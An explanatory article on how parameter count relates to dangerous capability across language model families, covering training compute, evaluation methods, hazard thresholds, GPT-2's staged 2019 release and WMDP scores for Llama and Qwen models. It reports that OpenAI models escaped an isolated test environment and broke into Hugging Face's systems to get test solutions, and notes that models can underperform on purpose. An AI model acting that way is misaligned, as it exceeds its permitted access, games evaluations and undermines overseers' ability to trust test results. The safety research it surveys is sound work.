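# Parameter count and dangerous capability in language model families

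## Model size, size tiers and how dangerous capability is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It computes each prediction using a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are adjusted during training until the predictions match the training text well. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which developers often include in its name. For example, a "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

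Most developers release models in families, with several sizes under one name and generation. Larger models in a family generally do better on tests of general ability, and some developers have withheld the largest because they thought it was the dangerous one. Withholding models by size is attractive because parameters are easy to count, while testing for danger is slow and uncertain. But it works only if larger models are consistently more dangerous, and parameter count is just one of several things that determine what a model can do.

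### Parameters, active parameters and training compute

A dense model, the simplest design, uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into blocks called experts and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller count of active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both figures for two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active; the smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times the size of the smaller by total count and 1.4 times by active count.

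The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, because the computer must keep every expert loaded. OpenAI compresses most of the weights to 4.25 bits each. At that precision, the larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The active parameter count largely determines the arithmetic per token, and therefore speed and price. Some customers want the best answers, some want cheap or fast ones, and some want to run a model on their own hardware, so developers have commercial reasons, unrelated to danger, to offer several sizes.

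Closed developers, who sell access to their models but don't release the weights, generally disclose the size order of their models but not the parameter counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of its family, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. A model's place in this order is its size tier. Outsiders can use tiers to compare models within a family, but they cannot tell whether the smallest model of one generation has more parameters than the largest of an earlier one.

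Size also leaves open how much training a model has had. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, and the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. Training a 70B model on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Training a 7B model on 14 trillion tokens takes the same number, so the smaller model costs as much to train but about a tenth as much to run. This is one reason why some lawmakers set thresholds in training compute instead of parameters.

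For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the active parameter count. The gpt-oss pair shows how far the measures can diverge. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger model and just over a tenth of that for the smaller, although their active counts differ by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, presumably more training tokens for the larger model, but OpenAI describes the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens".

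### What changes capability at a fixed size

Two models with the same parameter count can have very different capabilities. Both the content and the quantity of the training data matter. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the gpt-oss training data to try to lower one dangerous ability without changing model size. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's skill. Reasoning training rewards a model for working through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. Such improvements have steadily raised capability density, which is the parameter count a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by the model's own parameter count.

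Users can also set how much a model with reasoning training thinks per question. The gpt-oss models have three effort levels, and OpenAI published scores for each. The scores here are percentages, measured without tools.

| Test | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
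| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

In mathematics, the small model at high effort beats the large one at low effort by 41 points, and the two score nearly the same when both use high effort. On the science questions, longer thinking closes only part of the gap. OpenAI attributes this to the smaller model's size, since those questions depend more on knowledge. On the medical conversations, longer thinking closes almost none of the gap. How much size matters therefore depends on the task, and it also varies among dangerous tasks.

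Measured capability also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task and checks its output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, compared models in a minimal scaffold with the same models in outside developers' best scaffolds. The better scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of software-engineering tasks by almost 40% in late 2024. Over the period the institute charted, a new model in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The advantage had narrowed by the latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds were losing their effect or the tasks had become too easy. In the institute's own cyber tests, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold added nearly ten percentage points.

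### Testing for dangerous capability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, a high score on a hard exam is not dangerous in itself, because the danger depends on who uses the skill and what obstacle it helps them overcome. Good advice on a virology protocol may matter to a trained biologist with a laboratory but hardly at all to a novice without one.

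The cheapest tests are question sets. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI compare the common ones in biology and rate the Virology Capabilities Test as the most informative. Its questions concern practical laboratory problems with answers that are hard to find online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By contrast, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, many of which Ho and Berg liken to a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers general biology work, and its makers did not design it to measure risk. A low score on such sets is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out most of what makes the real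 task difficult. This difference matters particularly when assessing small models.

Agent tasks give the model a computer, tools and a goal. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many such steps together. Cyberattack suits this kind of test because real attacks also take place on computers, but for the same reason a test can turn into a real attack. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain the test solutions.

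In a human uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the internet, then compare what each achieves. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An attacker would still have to carry out the protocol, and CSIS also cites a trial of mid-2025 models in which 153 participants did the laboratory work themselves. Access to AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the stages. A trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, so the result makes a large uplift less likely but doesn't show that there is none. Ho and Berg point out that laboratory trials may overstate the help a model gives, because the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it, because a real attacker would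 have more time and determination. Uplift studies are also expensive, so a developer releasing three model sizes has a reason to run them on only one.

### Hazard thresholds and why a test gives a lower bound

Developers' published safety frameworks link test scores to decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and describe the logic these frameworks should follow as "if-then": if a measure of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if they cannot, the company pauses. The hazard threshold is the level of dangerous capability that triggers the safeguard requirement.

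OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer includes persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

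No single score determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI attaches an "indicative threshold" to each automated test, often the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and an internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence. In the GPT-5.6 card, the best model in the family scored 43.5% on one set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the expert threshold of 54%, yet OpenAI treated all three sizes as High in biology based on the evidence as a whole. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and that many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. Whether a model is judged to be above or below a threshold therefore depends partly on its developer's judgment.

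Tests also err toward underestimating what a model can do, because elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full capability, is never complete. OpenAI asks for versions of the model that hardly ever refuse, the best scaffolds available and, where it plans to release the weights, additional training of the kind an attacker might do. It still regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The UK AI Security Institute says it may underestimate models because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them the maximum thinking time and does not always build a custom scaffold. Models can also underperform on purpose when instructed to, though the institute had not seen one do so unprompted.

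A rule-out, meaning a finding that a model is below a threshold, therefore holds only for the tools and methods available at the time. It can also fail before anyone has shown that the model is above the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Within a month, OpenAI had enough evidence for a positive finding. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at Critical because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Because the finding depends on the right tools, the same weights with poorer tools might have been rated below Critical.

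### Why the question is sharper for open weights

If a developer wrongly rules out a dangerous capability in a model it hosts, it can still add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a model with open weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes that simple, inexpensive techniques remove a model's trained refusals, that users can switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. OpenAI gives the same reason for treating its open models as a separate kind of risk.

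A developer that publishes the weights of its two smaller models and withholds the largest reduces danger only if both published models are below the hazard threshold. They must stay below it for as long as copies exist, even after outsiders fine-tune them and build better scaffolds. Tests at release give only a lower bound on capability, so they are least informative about whether the models will meet these conditions.

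### Three claims about size and danger

The case for withholding only the largest model combines three claims that people seldom separate. The ordering claim is that within one release the largest model has the most dangerous capability. The separation claim is that the largest model is above the hazard threshold and the next size down is below it. The stability claim is that the parameter count at which models cross the threshold stays the same over time. An invented example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a test of dangerous capability runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and a developer releases two generations a year apart.

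| Invented model | Parameter count | Score, first generation | Score, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8B | 22 | 54 |
| Middle | 30B | 56 | 68 |
| Largest | 200B | 71 | 80 |

The largest model scores highest in both generations, so the ordering claim holds. The separation claim fails in the first generation because the 30B model already exceeds the threshold, so a developer that held back only the 200B model would have released a hazardous one. The stability claim fails a year later, when an 8B model reaches a score that previously required more parameters.

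Separation is the most fragile of the claims because it depends on where the threshold is set and how hard the testers try. With a threshold of 65, separation holds for the first generation, because the middle model scores 56 and the largest scores 71. But a better scaffold that added ten points, about what the British testers gained in two weeks, would raise the middle model to 66 and end the separation with no change to the model's weights.

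A smaller model that outscored the largest in its family, under equal elicitation and by more than chance, would be evidence against the ordering claim. Isolated reversals are weak evidence. For example, the mid-sized Terra scored highest in its family, at 84.1%, on a 60-question biology test in the GPT-5.6 card. But the sampling error on 60 questions is nearly five points, OpenAI considers the test saturated, and refusals count as correct answers, so a model can raise its score by refusing more often. OpenAI relies on the ordering claim elsewhere in the card. After ruling out Critical cyber capability for Sol, it applied the result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and weaker on related tests.

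The separation claim fails if the next size down also reaches the threshold, or if the largest model does not, because then there is no hazard to withhold. A developer's own classification of each size is the most direct evidence, as long as the developer tested the smaller models as thoroughly as the largest. Otherwise, a low score for the middle model may only reflect weak testing.

Evidence against the stability claim has to come from a later model with fewer parameters that crosses a threshold earlier models of that size did not cross. The test and the threshold must stay the same across the comparison, or a change in measurement could be mistaken for a change in the models. For closed families, whose parameter counts are secret, the closest substitute is a smaller tier that reaches the capability level of an earlier, larger one. This shows that the dangerous capability has reached a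 smaller tier, but not at what parameter count.

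## GPT-2 in 2019: a release staged by parameter count

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on text from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released the smallest model immediately and the other three in order of size over the next nine months. This was the first prominent case of a developer using parameter count to decide what to publish, seven years before Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. It is unusually well documented because OpenAI and its partners compared several sizes while the largest was still private.

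### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or automate spam and phishing. The evidence at that point was mainly samples of the model's writing. The full model usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. The announcement did not compare how useful the four model sizes would be to a propagandist or a spammer.

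OpenAI also kept back the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not commit to releasing the full model. The company did not move to what it called a "staged release" until May, MIT Technology Review reported.

In May, OpenAI released the 355M model. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M, and later as 124M, 355M and 774M.) The company now explained that the pauses between releases would give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each release before the next. It judged the 355M model's misuse risk to be higher than the smallest model's but "substantially lower than that of 1.5B", and it thought many others could already train a similar model. Alongside the release, it published a large set of text samples from all four sizes and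 began sharing the two unreleased models with selected researchers.

The 774M model followed in August, with a template legal agreement for sharing models privately. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' research or any malicious use of the 774M model gave it a reason not to. The full model came out on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

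OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It said it staged the release by size because larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, and because experience with the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, while four outside institutions studied credibility, extremist use, bias and detection. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. Such monitoring can find amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably miss a state or a sophisticated criminal group.

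### How credible readers found each size

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiments, the models continued a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The researchers generated 20 continuations per model and kept the three or four most readable, as a human propagandist might. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time and those from the 774M and 1.5B models around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the real article. Doubling the parameter count from 774M therefore made no measurable difference to credibility when a person chose the best outputs.

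In a second survey, in October 2019, no one hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model from the first sentence of the same article, and a simple program removed advertisements and other stray text. About 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, each read a different story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The survey did not include the smallest model.

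The gain per doubling in the table is the rise in score divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two parameter counts. The calculation uses 1,558M parameters for the largest model, the more exact figure OpenAI gave in August.

| Model | Released in 2019 | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Gain over previous size | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | February | not surveyed | – | – |
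| 355M | May | 6.07 | – | – |
| 774M | August | 6.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 1.5B | November | 6.91 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The 1.5B model scored 0.19 points higher on credibility than the 774M model, about a third of the gain from 355M to 774M. The gain from 355M to 774M was statistically significant, but the gain from 774M to 1.5B was not. The credibility score is the sum of three answers on a four-point scale, which gives ten possible totals, so one point is one step on one question. A gain of 0.19 is equivalent to about one reader in five rating one of the three qualities one step higher.

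Kreps and McCain saw a possible advantage for the largest model among its best stories. Nineteen readers gave the 1.5B model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model, but a difference of five readers in samples of 200 could easily arise by chance. The *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article that followed compared the full distributions of scores and found no detectable difference between the two largest models (p = 0.96). This does not prove that the models were equal. Kreps and McCain expected that a larger sample would show a real difference, though any such difference would still be small.

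OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase in credibility found in the survey made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model. The company had released the other three sizes before the survey, so the result could inform only the last release.

Generated text can also be credible without persuading readers or causing harm. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on policy. Believable text might still be enough for spam or impersonation. The researchers were not fully independent of OpenAI, since Brundage worked there and Kreps and McCain had early access to the models under a non-disclosure agreement.

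### How well software could detect each size

OpenAI also compared the model sizes by how easily software could detect their output, since detection helps platforms remove fake text. Its first detector was a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs. On an equal mix of human and generated text, where guessing would be right half the time, it was 88% accurate for the 124M model and 74% for the 1.5B model. When OpenAI restricted each model to the 40 most likely next words, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, respectively. For the largest model, this restriction raised accuracy by 19 points, more than the 14-point difference between the smallest and largest models without it.

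A stronger detector, based on RoBERTa, a separate language model, recognised text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy. Its performance depended on which model's text it was trained on. In one set of tests, a detector trained on text from the 124M model was 99% accurate on that model's output, 91% on the 774M model's and 79% on the 1.5B model's. A detector trained on text from the 1.5B model was 96% to 97% accurate on all four sizes. Training on the largest model's text therefore nearly eliminated the difference in detection accuracy between the two largest models.

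Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar model called GROVER, argued that developers should release large generators because they are the best tools for detecting their own text. Solaiman and colleagues weakened this argument when they found that RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. RoBERTa needed only examples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May without publishing the larger models.

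None of these detection methods was a working defence. In August, OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector with 95% accuracy that erred equally often on human and generated text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts. The simple classifier fell short of OpenAI's standard even for the 124M model, which had been public since February.

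### Replications before the full release

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2. In its February announcement, it argued only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had publicly released a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters.

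In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. He used free computing time from Google, put in around 200 hours of work and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

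Leahy's model was also much weaker than OpenAI's. An *Addendum* to the announcement compares the two by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's replica 109.47. Leahy attributed the gap to differences in the training set-up and thought the replica less dangerous at generating text than OpenAI's smallest model, which had less than a tenth of the parameters. A rule based on parameter count would have treated the replica and the full GPT-2 as equally dangerous.

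The replication that became public came from Brown University, between OpenAI's August release and its final one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had trained a 1.5B model by adapting GROVER's code. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, found that the model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets, and published the weights. They argued that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to reproduce, and that GPT-2 was not. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, likewise concludes that malicious groups with enough skill and computing power could reproduce the model.

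The delay gave at least six months in which no comparable model was public, but not the full nine. Once the Brown weights were available, withholding OpenAI's version could do little to stop a determined user. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### What staging by size could and could not do

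If danger rises with size, releasing the smallest model first limits the damage from a mistake and gives defenders something to study, even if no one knows at what size the danger begins. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, says the purpose is to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Some of this happened during the nine months of GPT-2's release, when OpenAI developed a better detector and outside researchers ran experiments on models that the public did not yet have. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some still recommended staging. It was proposed again in 2026. Solaiman also pointed out that staging fails if the withheld model leaks, as the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its first hosted release.

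The main objection is that OpenAI used size as a proxy for danger, which nobody had measured. In February it had no test of misuse and no threshold at which a model would be too capable to release safely. Nine months later, Solaiman and colleagues still considered it "currently unclear how to compare the misusability of two large language models", especially after fine-tuning. Without a measure, a stage with no observed misuse was hard to interpret. It might have meant that the model was harmless, that attackers had not yet used it, or that OpenAI could not detect them.

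The claim that larger GPT-2 models posed more risk still holds up fairly well. Larger models wrote more credible news, and their text was harder to detect, although there was no clear difference in credibility between the two largest. This supports OpenAI's decision to release the smaller models first.

The separation claim has much less support. OpenAI never defined a hazard threshold for the 1.5B model to exceed, and the 774M model's output was almost as credible. Even the smallest model could be put to one of the feared uses. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by David Adelani and others, who fine-tuned the 124M model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. If the threshold had been the ability to write such reviews, OpenAI's first release would already have exceeded it.

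GPT-2 alone cannot settle the stability claim. The cost of training a model of a given size clearly did change. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that in May 2024 a single server could train the 124M model from scratch for $20. Opinions about the danger changed too. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the original decision, on how hard it is to predict when a risk will arrive, even for someone who correctly foresees the risk itself. By then, anyone could download models much larger than the one OpenAI had withheld.

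## Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5: hazardous knowledge measured from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters

OpenAI and its partners compared GPT-2 models of different sizes by how credible their text was and how easily software could detect it. By 2024, researchers also had a test for hazardous knowledge, which is one part of dangerous capability, and companies had published the weights of model families with a far wider range of sizes. Meta's Llama 3 models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Because anyone can download these models, outsiders could ask each one the same questions and compare the scores with known parameter counts.

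### What the WMDP benchmark measures

The test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test with 4,157 questions, and later versions are shorter. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one of the company's open models, used 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry.

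Specialists in each field first outlined how an attack might proceed, from the initial idea to the release of a pathogen or the break-in to a network, and identified what an attacker would need to know along the way. Because publishing that knowledge would have helped attackers, the specialists wrote questions about closely related knowledge instead, such as the earlier research that a dangerous method builds on or a single component of a weapon. Two other experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and the group dropped any that seemed too sensitive.

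As a check on the proxy, Li and colleagues gave 122 of the dropped questions, all in biology, to a 7B model and a 34B model. Both scored about as well as they had on the public questions. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous ones. Li and colleagues draw weaker conclusions from high scores than from low ones, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

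### Scores at ten sizes

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran WMDP on five sizes of model from each family. For each question, they took the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Release | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
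|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.2 | 57 | 40 | 36 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 66 | 46 | 40 |
| Llama 8B | 3.1 | 73 | 53 | 46 |
| Llama 70B | 3.1 | 83 | 67 | 56 |
| Llama 70B | 3.3 | 82 | 65 | 57 |
| Llama 405B | 3.1 | 85 | 73 | 62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 2.5 | 51 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.5 | 67 | 44 | 41 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.5 | 75 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.5 | 81 | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen 72B | 2.5 | 84 | 64 | 63 |

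In both families, every size outscored the next size down in all three subjects. The Llama models come from three releases, so differences in training could account for some of the gaps. But scores also rise with size among the 8B, 70B and 405B models, which all come from Llama 3.1. The two 70B models come from different releases, and their scores differ by at most two points. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that the models' refusals hid most of the difference between sizes.

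### Whether the 405B model stands apart

Comparing the steps between sizes requires a common unit, because the steps are unequal. The usual choice is the gain per tenfold increase in parameters:

gain per tenfold increase = difference in score ÷ log₁₀(ratio of parameter counts)

The Llama biology score rises by 28 points from 1B to 405B parameters, an average of 10.7 points per tenfold increase (the base-10 logarithm of 405 is 2.61). The averages for chemistry and cybersecurity are 12.7 and 10.0. For Qwen, they are 15.3 in biology, 12.5 in chemistry and 13.4 in cybersecurity. The Llama gains slow down, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the gain at each step, using the 3.1 release for the 70B model.

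| Llama step | Ratio of sizes | Biology, points per tenfold | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B to 3B | 3.0 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| 3B to 8B | 2.7 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 8B to 70B | 8.8 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 70B to 405B | 5.8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The step from 70B to 405B brings the smallest gain in biology and chemistry, and about the smallest in cybersecurity. If the 405B model had continued the trend from 8B to 70B, it would have scored about 91% in biology, 78% in chemistry and 64% in cybersecurity. It scored 85%, 73% and 62%. These figures give no sign of a jump in hazardous knowledge at the largest size.

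Some of the differences are also small compared with the measurement error. For scores in this range, Meta gives margins of about two points either way in biology and cybersecurity and more than four in chemistry. The 405B model's two-point lead over the 70B model in biology could therefore be due to chance. Its six-point lead in cybersecurity is too large to be chance, and its six-point lead in chemistry is borderline.

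Scores on the biology questions may be near their ceiling. In Meta's later tests, two newer models, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.4% and 86.3%. If strong models all score near 85%, the test can no longer measure the differences between them.

### Meta's uplift tests of the 70B and 405B models

Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta also tested whether its models helped people plan a biological or chemical attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, several hundred relevant papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored each plan on how well it covered acquisition, production, weaponisation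 and delivery.

Llama 3 gave no significant uplift, either overall or when Meta analysed the 70B and 405B models separately. The study is one of the few with human participants to include two sizes from one family, and it found no sign that the larger model was more dangerous. Meta says it checked statistically that the sample was large enough, but does not report the number of teams or their scores. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed, or how large a difference between the two models.

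The cyberattack study tested only the 405B model. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half novices with technical backgrounds. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge using only the internet, then an hour on a similar challenge using both the internet and the model. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

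Volunteers used the model in the second hour, so they could apply what they had learned in the first, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. But some were short of time in that session or reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would understate the benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

Meta also ran the 70B and 405B models without human help in a simulated ransomware attack. Both found open ports and services on the target machine, but neither broke in, despite 20 attempts by the 70B model and 23 by the 405B model. The 405B model did best of all the models Wan and colleagues tested on small exercises in exploiting flawed programs.

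A phishing test produced the opposite order. When the models tried to talk a simulated victim into a security mistake, the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B model in 14%. With 250 conversations per model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, another copy of the 70B model played the victim and judged the outcome, which may have given the 70B model an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence against the ordering claim, but it does show that a family's order on knowledge questions need not carry over to persuasion.

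### From a multiple-choice score to real danger

WMDP scores overstate what models know, because the wording of the options gives some answers away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on all the biology questions, close to FAR.AI's 73%. Its score fell to 64.6% on a subset chosen to exclude such shortcuts, and to 46.3% on questions it had to complete without a list of options. Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 63.9% on the full set to 38.1% without options. Both models lost about 26 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. If that holds more widely, shortcuts raise all the scores without much changing how models of different sizes rank.

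More seriously, models with equal WMDP scores can differ in practical skill. Meta tested four open models on WMDP and on harder benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, BioLP-Bench, in which models must find the error that would ruin a laboratory protocol, and Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. All figures except those for Cybench are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | Virology test | BioLP-Bench | WMDP cyber | Cybench challenges solved |
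|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 15.9 | 70.5 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 25.0 | 61.4 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 83.2 | 25.7 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 10 |
| Code World Model (32B) | 78.1 | 23.8 | 17.7 | 63.6 | 10 |

Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP biology but differ by 13 points on virology and nine on BioLP-Bench. Llama 70B and 405B, which nearly tie in biology, could likewise differ more in practical skill, although Meta's uplift study found no sign of this.

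In cybersecurity, the model with the best WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges. The difference of four challenges out of 40 is too small to show that models with higher WMDP scores are worse at hacking, and partial scores on a second set of hacking exercises matched the WMDP ranking more closely. None of the four models completely took over any of the ten machines in that second set, even though scores on the WMDP cyber questions were as high as 70%.

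*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly loose connection in 12 commercial models. It measured the models' chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to persistent harmful requests, and how usable their answers were once they complied. These measures correlated at 0.33 to 0.56, so each only roughly predicts the others. Resistance matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove refusals, but the weak correlation between knowledge and usable answers still matters.

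Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 models for step-by-step laboratory instructions and found that models with better general reasoning scored higher. Since larger models in a family usually reason better, they would probably write better instructions too. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in the laboratory. The laboratory trial with 153 participants described earlier found no significant benefit from AI access.

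### Newer open families

Newer families show the same order on a test closer to actual misuse. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxin proteins and used software to check whether each result looked like a plausible protein and was likely to be toxic. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model's answer passed every check.

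| Family | Smallest size tested | Middle size | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2.1 (8B) | 3.5 (14B) | 11.6 (30B) |
| Ministral 3 | 0.0 (8B) | – | 1.4 (14B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 6.3 (8B) | – | 12.7 (70B) |
| gpt-oss | 18.4 (20B) | – | 43.3 (120B) |
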